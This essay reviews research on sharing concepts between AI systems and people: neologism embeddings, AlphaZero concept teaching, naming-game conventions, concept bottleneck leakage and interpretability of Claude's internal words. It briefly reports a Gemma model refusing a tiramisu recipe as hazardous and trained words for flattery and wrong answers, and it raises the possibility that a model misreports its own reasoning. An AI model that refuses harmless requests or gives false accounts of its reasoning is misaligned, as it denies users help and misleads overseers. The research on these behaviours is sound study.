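Researchers can add a new token to a language model and train only its embedding, the list of numbers the model first converts it into. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). To each of 700 questions, they added a request for a particular kind of answer, using the new word as the adjective. They paired each question with responses that had the property they wanted, such as being one sentence long, and with the model's ordinary responses. Training adjusted the new word's embedding to make the first kind of response more likely and the second less likely. All the other weights stayed fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

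The researchers scored each word by how much of the gap between ordinary answers and training answers it closed. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which puts the average at about two sentences. Across seven properties, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, the average was 92%, though the word for long answers closed only 36%.

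Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, needed only 4,096 numbers for each new word in the model Mistral 7B, compared with about 3.4 million for the fine-tuning they tested. Plain English instructions worked about as well as the new word for short answers, closing 94.8% of the gap against 95.5%. The instructions worked better for answers suited to children, closing 85.7% against 69.2%. When one prompt used both new words, the child-friendliness score fell to 23.4%.

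English already has good names for "short" and "suited to children", so a new word could add little. Hewitt and colleagues also tried a property that has no everyday name. They trained a word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. They trained it together with a word for short answers and another for answers with more numbers. When asked for the unnamed property alone, Gemma produced it 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. The new words also did better when the researchers asked for all three properties at once, scoring 0.48 against 0.39.

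This is better evidence for coining words, but it shows only that people can use such a word to give an instruction. They will often get the kind of answer they ask for without knowing what such answers have in common, and they couldn't tell whether a given answer qualified.

### What the model says a new word means

To find out what each new word meant to Gemma, Hewitt and colleagues asked it twelve questions about the word and had another model condense the replies into a description. For the word for wrong answers, Gemma had seen only examples, never a description, but it described such answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared them to a digital shrug. The researchers then replaced each new word in the prompt with its description and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. On average, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 92%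 for the words themselves.

Single-word synonyms did much worse. The first synonym the researchers tried closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best closed 39%. Some were also strange. One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median fell from 37 to 4, even though Gemini had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because both models treat it as a request to be brief and people don't.

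The check therefore shows that a description works on a model, not that a person would understand it. "Lack" works on a model, but a user who relied on Gemma's own explanation would have an ordinary English word for the concept and the wrong idea of what it meant.

The researchers also let Gemma read the new words but not produce them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds a second list of numbers for each new word, so that a model can learn to give answers containing it. Even then, an embedding trained for one model doesn't work in another, so every system in a conversation would need its own training.

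Most of these experiments teach human ideas to machines, but the position paper also includes a small attempt at the reverse. Hewitt and colleagues had an earlier Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a word for the answers it scored highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma scored those answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. Answers that were extremely "not good" averaged 3.2 and included a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe on the grounds that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. People can learn something from this about how Gemma judges answers, since refusals were often its lowest-scoring ones, but they could also describe that tendency in English.

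### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a better test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its concepts can't be copies of ours, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of its internal representations correspond to human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for representations that don't correspond to human concepts.

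AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, with a neural network to judge the positions. For a given position, the search yields a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along each line and looked for a direction in them, represented by a list of weights *v*, that separates good lines from bad:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step,

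where *z*⁺ is the network's activations in the preferred line, *z*⁻ is its activations in an inferior line, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Many directions satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most of the entries to zero. Such a direction is a candidate concept, something the preferred line has more of than the alternatives. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

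Two filters removed most of the risk that a candidate concept was noise or already known. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained another AI agent, which didn't yet have the concept, on positions that exemplified it. Unlike a random direction, a real concept should help the agent play similar positions. To test for novelty, they compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on games between human grandmasters, and kept only concepts with information that the human games lacked.

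In one example, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened black king. Most players would attack at once by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero retreats the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles built from the concepts, studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves, and attempted new puzzles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that one player found AlphaZero's moves 0% of the time before the teaching and 42% afterwards. The others improved from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

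All four players improved, but these percentages are consistent with about a dozen puzzles per phase, so the smallest gain could be just one more puzzle solved. The researchers taught every player, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the gain came from practice alone. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

The study also introduced no new words. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, and Schut and colleagues say that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. They describe the one above as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would cover a great many ordinary plans. So the study supports the claim that people can acquire a machine's concepts but leaves open whether a word would help them do so. Examples may even be enough, though grandmasters have spent decades learning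 which features of a position matter, which makes it much easier for them to guess what several examples have in common. A chess player can also use a concept alone, whereas two doctors who had both learned a program's new group of patients from examples would still need a name for it.

### How a new label spreads

Someone who learns a new label gains little from it until other people use it too. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) studied how groups settle on labels when they start with none. They created 1,500 strange shapes, each blending smoothly into the next, and recruited 1,480 people online. In each round, two people saw the same three shapes. One typed a label of up to six characters for a highlighted shape, and the other used the label to try to pick out that shape. Both earned ten cents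 if the choice was right and lost one cent if it was wrong. Some people played at least 100 rounds with the same partner, while others played in groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50 and changed partners each round.

Separate pairs ended up with very different vocabularies, sharing only 6% of their labels. Two groups of fifty overlapped far more, with about half of all the labels that either used common to both, even though their members suggested many more labels than the pairs did. The groups also divided the shapes in similar places, which shows that categories can converge even when, as here, the things being categorized have no natural boundaries.

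Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by how many people think of a label independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of people would call a certain shape "crab" and 5% would call it "sumo", and that a label takes hold once a quarter of a group has thought of it. In a pair, one person is enough, so "sumo" has about a 10% chance of taking hold, as do dozens of other rare labels. In a group of fifty, thirteen people have to think of the label, which happens 78% of the time for "crab" and practically never for "sumo". Large groups therefore reliably filter out the rare labels and end up with the same common ones.

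The researchers then tested whether "crab" succeeded because it was a better description. They ran six groups of 24 in which 37% of the members were confederates trained to use rare labels such as "sumo" for shapes that others tended to call crabs. The rare labels prevailed in every group. A label that few people would think of can therefore become standard if enough people keep using it.

It is surprising that a minority can change a shared label, because someone who switches alone should benefit only if they meet the new label in more than half of their exchanges. The reason may be that people respond to their recent partners and not to the whole population. Suppose each person in a large population remembers five partners and uses whichever of two labels most of them used. If 25% of the population always uses the new label, about 10% of everyone else will by chance have met it at least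 three times out of five. They switch, which makes the label more common and leads more people to switch, and soon everybody uses it. If only 15% always use it, the process stalls with about a fifth of the population using the new label. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports that laboratory experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, while estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3% to 40%.

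The players in Guilbeault's experiment had no existing word for the shapes and earned money for matching each other's labels. A hospital that wants a new word for a group of patients can at most offer a similar reward. The word only has to be useful if the group has never had a name, but a word that replaces "urgent" has to displace it everywhere it is already used.

### Conventions among language models

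AI systems may also settle on labels among themselves. In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Ashery and colleagues had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. Two copies at a time each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each prompt included the copy's last five rounds but didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter after about 15 rounds per member, while the fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

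Some letters were more likely to win than others, although all should have had an equal chance. This was partly because some models preferred certain letters from the start, but a preference could also develop where there had been none. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, copies of Llama 3.1 began by picking each about half the time, so testing one copy on its first choice would not have revealed a bias. After two failed rounds, however, the copies responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased copy would have chosen Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 did so only 45% of the time. M had a small lead by the third round, and the lead grew in later rounds.

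Ashery and colleagues also added copies that always used the other letter. The share of these copies needed to overturn an established letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such copies. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures may not hold for current systems. The groups also contained only copies of a single model and no people, and the letters had no meaning, unlike labels such as "urgent" and "standard". The study does show that tests on individual systems can miss a bias that appears when they interact.

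### The cost of teaching people

This suggests that the shared vocabulary can change. Whether it should depends partly on the effort involved, and people usually find it harder to learn a machine's labels than a machine does to learn theirs. Four of the best chess players in the world studied AlphaZero's moves and still missed around half or more of the test puzzles. An ordinary user has less expertise and time. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim themselves say that a new word works only if the learner can grasp its concept.

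The number of new words matters a great deal. In simulations in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, doubling the number of agents roughly doubled the interactions they needed to agree on signals, but doubling the number of meanings and signals roughly quadrupled them. At that rate, forty new words would take 64 times as much practice as five. These agents were building a code from nothing, whereas someone learning a new English word can ask what it means. Still, the result is a reason to add a few well-chosen words rather than translate everything the machine distinguishes.

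New words cause problems for machines too. Zheng and colleagues, as summarised by Park and colleagues, found that replacing one word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym almost halved the quality of machine translation.

Defenders can reply that most people don't need to master the concept. Under Putnam's division of linguistic labour, people can talk about gold without being able to recognise it, because they can rely on experts who do. Similarly, ward staff could use "six-hour patients" to mean whichever patients the program marks, once they know what to do for them. A few specialists would need to understand the category well enough to notice when the program misapplied it. This arrangement works for labels that come with an instruction, such as "check again every hour", but less well if each person has to judge how the concept applies to a new case, as a chess player does.

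The comparison should also include the drawbacks of keeping the old words. If the program identifies a group of patients that no existing label fits, staff will either not get the warning or get it under a name that suggests the wrong treatment. An hour's training is worthwhile for a grouping that comes up daily and affects whether patients survive, but not for most of the categories inside a network.

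### Words that nobody chose

A more serious worry is who decides which words people use. An assistant can use the same word with millions of people. It may adapt to a user within a conversation, but it starts the next one with the same habits, much like the confederates who kept saying "sumo". If its words spread as theirs did, a company's training choices could determine what a large population calls things, and perhaps where it draws the boundaries between them. The company might not have chosen those words, since groups of interacting systems can develop preferences that none of them began with.

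No experiment described here tests this directly. Guilbeault and colleagues studied people, while Ashery and colleagues studied language models and left populations that mix people and models for future work. People also talk to family and coworkers who use the old words, and they can ignore an assistant's vocabulary when it doesn't suit them.

Even if the worry is justified, it isn't a good reason to avoid coining words. An assistant that uses only existing words can still, by choosing among them, make one more common or gradually shift what that word covers. This is hard to notice. A nurse knows to ask what an unfamiliar word means, but if the program says "urgent" for patients she would have called "standard", she may assume that it has information about them that she lacks.

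People can also change the shared vocabulary deliberately. The Royal College of Physicians set a standard for early warning scores, and a professional body could do the same for a category that an AI discovered. It could test whether the category predicts anything useful and whether staff apply it consistently before naming it. Triage has bodies with the authority to do this, but everyday words such as "mature" or "rude" don't, and a widely used assistant could have more influence over those.

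## What is lost when a system reports in human labels?

A program can lose information every time it calls a patient "urgent", even if it and its users agree completely on which patients are urgent. The four views differ on how much this matters. If labels give a partner all the information they need, a system has little reason to keep a more detailed internal model. Otherwise, it needs such a model, better labels, or both.

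### One word for 51 and 99

Suppose a program accurately estimates each patient's chance of needing intensive care and reports "urgent" for any chance above 50%. A nurse who hears only the label can't tell a patient at 51% from one at 99%.

For some decisions she doesn't need the scores. If the hospital's rule is that a doctor sees everyone above 50 immediately, the label "urgent" is enough. It is less useful for decisions that the cut-off wasn't designed for. If one doctor is free and two urgent patients are waiting, she has to guess which to send first, and she will be wrong half the time. If urgent scores are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the patient she sends first will have an average score of 75, compared with 83 if she could see the scores. If a transfer to a larger hospital is worthwhile only above 80, she can transfer every urgent patient, 60% of them needlessly, or transfer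 nobody, including the 40% who should go. The label also stays the same when a patient's score climbs from 51 to 99, although it changes when the score rises from 49 to 51.

A label also makes new evidence hard to use. Say a scan comes back clear, which is four times as likely for patients who won't need intensive care as for those who will. That divides the odds of needing intensive care by four, so a patient at 51% drops to 21%, while one at 99% drops only to 96%. The first can probably wait, but the second can't. If the nurse knows only that both are urgent, she has to start from the average for urgent patients, 75%, and gets 43% for both.

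Adding the score to the label avoids all of these losses, provided the nurse knows what it is a percentage of. Finer labels would do nearly as well for some decisions. If the program split "urgent" into five grades of ten points each, the average shortfall in choosing who goes first would fall from 8.3 points to 0.3. Most of that loss therefore comes from using a single word for half the scale rather than from using words at all.

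A score doesn't show what is wrong with the patient, though. Two patients at 80 need different treatment if one is bleeding and the other has a severe infection. The score also doesn't show which evidence the program has already counted. If the program included the clear scan when it calculated the 51, dividing the odds again would wrongly lower the figure to 21%. Giving a reason, such as "falling oxygen, despite a clear scan", helps prevent both mistakes. The reason can't replace the score, because it could be true of a patient at 51 or at 99.

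This supports the interface view's advice to keep a richer internal model, because a program that stored only "urgent" could not supply the score or the reason. It supports that advice only if people have decisions to make besides applying the cut-off.

### When a name keeps its meaning

A program's reason helps a nurse only if its words mean the same thing to her as they do in the program. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) sets out conditions for this and explains them through a game of "name transfer". In the nurse's version, she has a panel of knobs, one for each of her concepts, such as oxygen level and age, and a row of dials showing the program's internal variables. She turns the oxygen knob and looks for the dial that responds. If she can find it and follow what it does, she can safely call it "oxygen".

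In the simplest case, where each knob turns without moving the others, every dial she names must have the form

*M* = μ(*G*, *N*),

where *M* is the program's variable, *G* is a single human concept, *N* is random noise and μ is the rule connecting them. The first condition is that nothing else gets in. With the oxygen level held fixed, the dial must stay put when someone changes the patient's age or anything else. The second is that μ runs in one direction, so that raising the oxygen level always raises the dial on average, or always lowers it. A dial that read 3 at 98% oxygen, 9 at 95% and 1 at 90% would pass the first test and fail the second. It would contain all the information about oxygen, but the nurse couldn't guess what the next drop would do to it. A change of units, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, does no harm.

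Marconato and colleagues extend this to groups of variables. A program may store a position as a distance and an angle where a person thinks of "across" and "up", as long as the person can follow the conversion. They also accept a partial match. A program that judges whether apples are ripe needs its "red" to match ours, but might not need "blue". The match is always with particular people, since a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would baffle the patient.

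Developers usually check a program's concepts by comparing its labels with people's on a set of test cases. A high score doesn't establish that the concepts match, because the test cases contain only the combinations of features that happened to occur. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background. If every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow and no other animal does, a classifier that detects only snow will label them all correctly. To expose the error, someone has to change one feature at a time, for example by showing the classifier a dog in snow.

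The same thing can happen with less obvious mistakes. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned the shape and size of figures that were always in the centre of the picture. The figures then appeared near the edges, and a second program had to classify each as closer to the top-right or the bottom-left corner. It received only the network's variables for shape and size, which should have been useless, yet it did better than chance. Tests on centred figures would not have revealed that these variables also carried information about position.

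This is called leakage, and variables that meet both conditions can't leak. Marconato and colleagues also claim that if leakage on some task is zero, the variables contain nothing about the factors they should exclude. But their inequality shows only the converse, that variables containing nothing about those factors have zero leakage. Variables that revealed whether a figure was on the left or the right would show no leakage on a task about up and down, so zero leakage on one task doesn't guarantee zero leakage on another.

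### Forcing a prediction through human concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues put into their present form in 2020, can predict only from the concepts they report. In a model that detects melanoma, for example, the first stage scores concepts such as "streaks" and "dots" from 0 to 1 in a photograph of the patient's skin. The second stage uses only those scores to estimate whether the patient has melanoma. A doctor who sees that there are no streaks can set that score to 0, and the second stage recalculates its estimate.

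*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) explains why a concept-based model may not reason in human terms, using the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of the model's concepts is whether the tumour is high grade, meaning that it looks aggressive under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that.

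Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the biopsy image contains some clue to whether the cancer has spread. Any score above 0.5 counts as "high grade", so the model can give 0.9 to high-grade tumours that have spread and 0.7 to those that haven't, and still get the concept right every time. Training can reward it for doing so. Developers often train both stages together to minimise

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the final answer),

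where λ sets how much the concepts count. With the usual logarithmic penalty, lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.25 to the concept error. Moving from an even guess about treatment to 90% confidence in the right one takes 0.59 off the other error. Even with λ at 1, the model comes out ahead.

The second stage then learns to treat 0.9 as a sign that the cancer has spread. The screen correctly shows "high grade" for both groups, but inside the model the score now also indicates spread. Suppose the model mistakenly scores a high-grade tumour 0.3 and a doctor corrects it to 1. The second stage responds as if she had reported that the cancer had spread, and may recommend the wrong treatment.

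The digits that leak are the same kind that let the nurse tell 51 from 99. They helped her because they measured what the label described, but in a bottleneck they may measure something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it classify the person as male.

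Training the stages one after the other doesn't solve the problem if the second stage still learns from the first's graded scores. Developers can stop the leak by training the second stage on the true concept labels and passing it only a yes or no for each concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to limit the information passed on. Reducing the scores to yes or no also discards any useful detail in them.

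### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a concept's score reveals about the final answer than the true concept does:

leakage = max(0, [I(score; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] / H(answer)),

where I is mutual information and H is the total uncertainty about the answer. If treatment depended only on whether the cancer had spread, and this had nothing to do with grade, knowing the true grade would be no help in choosing a treatment. A score that fully revealed the spread would then have a leakage of 1, the maximum.

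They also compared pairs of models that score about the same on ordinary tests. Two models trained on simple coloured shapes differed only in λ, and both got nearly every concept and final answer right. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the true values, which should not lower accuracy. One model did as well as a second stage trained on the true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. In two other pairs, whose models also had nearly equal accuracy, the gaps were 14 and 30 points.

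Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the concepts the task required. This gives the convergence view some support. If a concept accounted for everything that connected the image with the answer, as a natural latent does for the parts it connects, the model would gain little by encoding extra information. But some leakage remained in models with graded scores even when the list of concepts was complete and λ was well chosen.

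Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built an artificial task in which they knew exactly which concepts mattered. The models had to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", according to their body parts. An ordinary neural network with no named concepts was right 88% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of standard bottleneck models before and after the researchers replaced uncertain concept scores with the true values:

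| Where the concepts came from | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| A list that people might draw up from a limited sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with a program labelling the pictures | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much accuracy is lost when a concept is missing. The sample contained only six of the ten kinds of robot foot, so the list had no concept that applied to the other four. Correcting the scores couldn't help with those, because none of the scores recorded whether an unfamiliar foot was pointed or flat. After correction, the model was correct on 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the others. Having the right concepts raised accuracy by about six points, which favours the view that the vocabulary should change. The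 last row is a reason not to let a machine choose the new words unchecked.

In the third row, true information reduced the model's accuracy to barely better than chance. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues took models trained on automated concepts, rounded the models' own answers to yes or no, and fed them back in. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no named concept had changed, because the models had been relying on the digits that the rounding removed. The robot task is a toy problem, so the size of the drop may not carry over, but the researchers saw the same pattern in two real datasets.

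A bottleneck is one of the most forceful ways to put human words into a machine's reasoning, yet the reasoning can still depend on something else. This counts against the simplest version of the view that speaking in human categories shapes thought. The words do constrain these models, since a score has to fall on the right side of 0.5 to count as correct, but the score can still vary widely within that side.

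The robot example also shows how average agreement with people can be misleading. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about roughly 80% of the concepts. The standard model gained 42% of what perfect corrections would have given it when the expert made the corrections, but only 11% when the language model did. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

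### Giving unnamed information its own place

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model confined to them will be too inaccurate to use. Given only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model without leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 unnamed variables alongside the same concepts was right 73.3% of the time, and its concept scores matched people's labels almost as well as the first model's did.

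Such leakage is "benign" only if the unnamed part supplies what the concepts miss and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. The second condition is usually impractical to measure directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga instead penalizes the model during training for wrong answers it gives when every concept is set to its true value. This trains the model to use the corrected concepts, and its accuracy then rises as people correct more of them.

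The paper also questions whether a model like this is any less interpretable than one without leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, about as many as two leak-free models trained separately. That is weak evidence, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and something besides the 22 concepts must account for the extra 26 points of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga also says that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a model that predicts from yes-or-no concepts alone, because those concepts fully determine its predictions, even when they are poor.

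The more persuasive argument is the practical one that a partial explanation is often useful if people know it is partial, and safer than a "high grade" label that also reflects the cancer's spread without their knowing. The design borrows from two of the views, because it keeps information that no human word covers, as the symbolic interface does, but also uses the human concepts to reach its answer. Keeping the unnamed variables separate would let developers check how much the answer depends on them, for example by setting them to their average values. If a patient's risk score fell from 80 to 55 when they did this, the nurse would know that the listed reasons left out a good deal.

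## Do the words a model can say carry its reasoning?

The developers of a concept bottleneck choose its words and force every prediction through them. Language models aren't built this way, but human categories still appear inside them. For example, features for pre-eclampsia were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the text hadn't named the condition. That finding is compatible with the interface view, in which the model reaches its conclusion in some other form and represents the word only so that it can output it. To test whether the conclusion depends on the word, researchers have to change the word inside the model and check whether the conclusion changes too.

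Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The "global workspace" is an idea from neuroscience, a small shared store that many separate processes can read from and write to.

### Finding the words a model might say

The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter what the model says, either straight away or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they computed

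J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), with t′ the same token as t or a later one.

Here h_ℓ(t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token t, h_final(t′) is the last layer's list for token t′, and the fraction is the rate at which the second changes with the first. The average covers a thousand short stretches of ordinary text. To read a set of activations, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

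scores = W · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ),

where norm rescales the list and W converts it into scores. The top tokens are the words that these activations generally make the model more likely to say.

The lens averages over many texts because a change can make a word more likely for reasons peculiar to one text. For example, a change might make "bank" more likely in a passage about rivers but less likely in one about music. Averaging largely cancels such effects and leaves the general tendency to say the word. The lens therefore gives each token a direction in the activations, a pattern that researchers can measure, add or remove.

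The model has more tokens than the list of activations has numbers, so combining enough of these word directions could produce any set of activations. The J-space includes only activations that can be built by adding a few of the directions, usually 25 at most. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such combination. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this part has meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. *J-Space* (2026), an independent article on Hugging Face, cautions that this percentage does not measure how much information the J-space holds.

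### Swapping the spider for an ant

Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" direction and the "ant" direction the activations contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

h_new = h + (b − a) · v_spider + (a − b) · v_ant,

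where a is the amount of "spider", b is the amount of "ant" and each v is a word direction. Everything else stayed as it was, and the model answered 6.

On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to have used the animal before it worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the "ant" direction simply contained a bit of "6", which would have changed the answer without any reasoning about ants.

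A swap could also work if the word were one of several equally good copies of the same idea. To test this, the researchers built a representation of each unspoken step without the lens, by averaging the model's activations over various prompts that implied that step. They split this representation into its J-space part, typically 10–15% of the variation, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part redirected the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time. When they also held the relevant word directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had come from later layers turning it back into words.

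This result is much stronger evidence against the interface view than finding "spider" in the activations. If the model prepared the word only for conversation, changing it should have altered what the model would call the animal but not how many legs it said the animal had. Such a small component matters so much partly because the next layer amplifies word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

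### One country, several questions

The same swap can redirect several kinds of reasoning. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, adds that the model gave the currency as the yuan.

France is close to the best case, though. The full test covered countries, months, animals and numbers, with four questions about each. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries, 34 of the 96 with months and animals, and none of the 48 with numbers. Most failures occurred when the original word had been only weakly active.

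The researchers also followed a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7), and replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70 (63 + 7), so later steps used these results. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The two numbers had been added outside the J-space, and their sum then appeared in it.

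That fits how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Words seem to carry results from one step to the next, while at least some of the steps themselves use something other than words. A word inside the model then works rather like a triage level, which several hospital departments can act on without repeating the assessment.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the research, Dehaene and Naccache also make the connection with the addition example. They suggest that the J-space may give a model only limited access to its own methods, as introspection does for people, but say the evidence for this is still thin. If they are right, a model could reason with human words and still give a false account of how it reasoned.

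### When a word is present but makes no difference

The lens can also show a word that the task at hand doesn't depend on. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. For a Spanish passage, they exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question:

| Task | Original result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
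| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first three kinds of answer changed on nearly every trial, and the last two hardly changed. But the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so someone who read only the lens would have concluded that the model used the word "Spanish" to write Spanish.

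The researchers made the swap only at the words of the question, so the model could still have picked up the language from the passage. A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every token. Sonnet 4.5 was continuing text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't affect where the lines broke. When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S.

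Both experiments partly support the interface view. The model does some skilled work without the word and brings it in when someone asks for it. The results also resemble thinking for speaking. In another test, the label "adjective" appeared while the model read a passage when the researchers had asked it to name the next word's part of speech, but not when they had asked only for the next word, although the model correctly supplied an adjective. But the first-letter and spider questions go beyond thinking for speaking. In the first-letter question, the model used a number that it never had to say.

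A label can even change while the model's other information about the thing stays the same. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" became much more active in the J-space. A separate measure of whether the code was Python, taken from the rest of the activations, barely changed, though it did change for real Python code. So the model can reason about something under a label that doesn't fit while still representing what the thing is.

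### What remains without the J-space

To test how much the model depends on these words in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every token, varying the number of layers affected. They kept the direction for any word the model was about to say, so that the removal wouldn't simply block its answers.

The widest removal brought accuracy close to zero on questions with an unspoken middle step. The model also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. It stayed fluent and did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions.

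Recall of simple facts survives only partly, although Anthropic's summary lists it among the abilities that survive. Performance also fell below Haiku 4.5's on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce facts without a list of options. Recognising the right answer seems to need the J-space less than producing it does.

On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to written words taking over from words in the activations. If so, a chain of thought and the J-space serve some of the same functions, and the model needs words for intermediate results in either case.

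Removing a word from a model's J-space can impair its reasoning about a concept while leaving it able to name that concept. The model read sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip that included croissants and the Louvre. When the researchers removed "France" from the earlier part of the J-space's layers, the model could still say which country the sentence described. But when it had to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe, it became about five times as likely to wrongly name the implied one.

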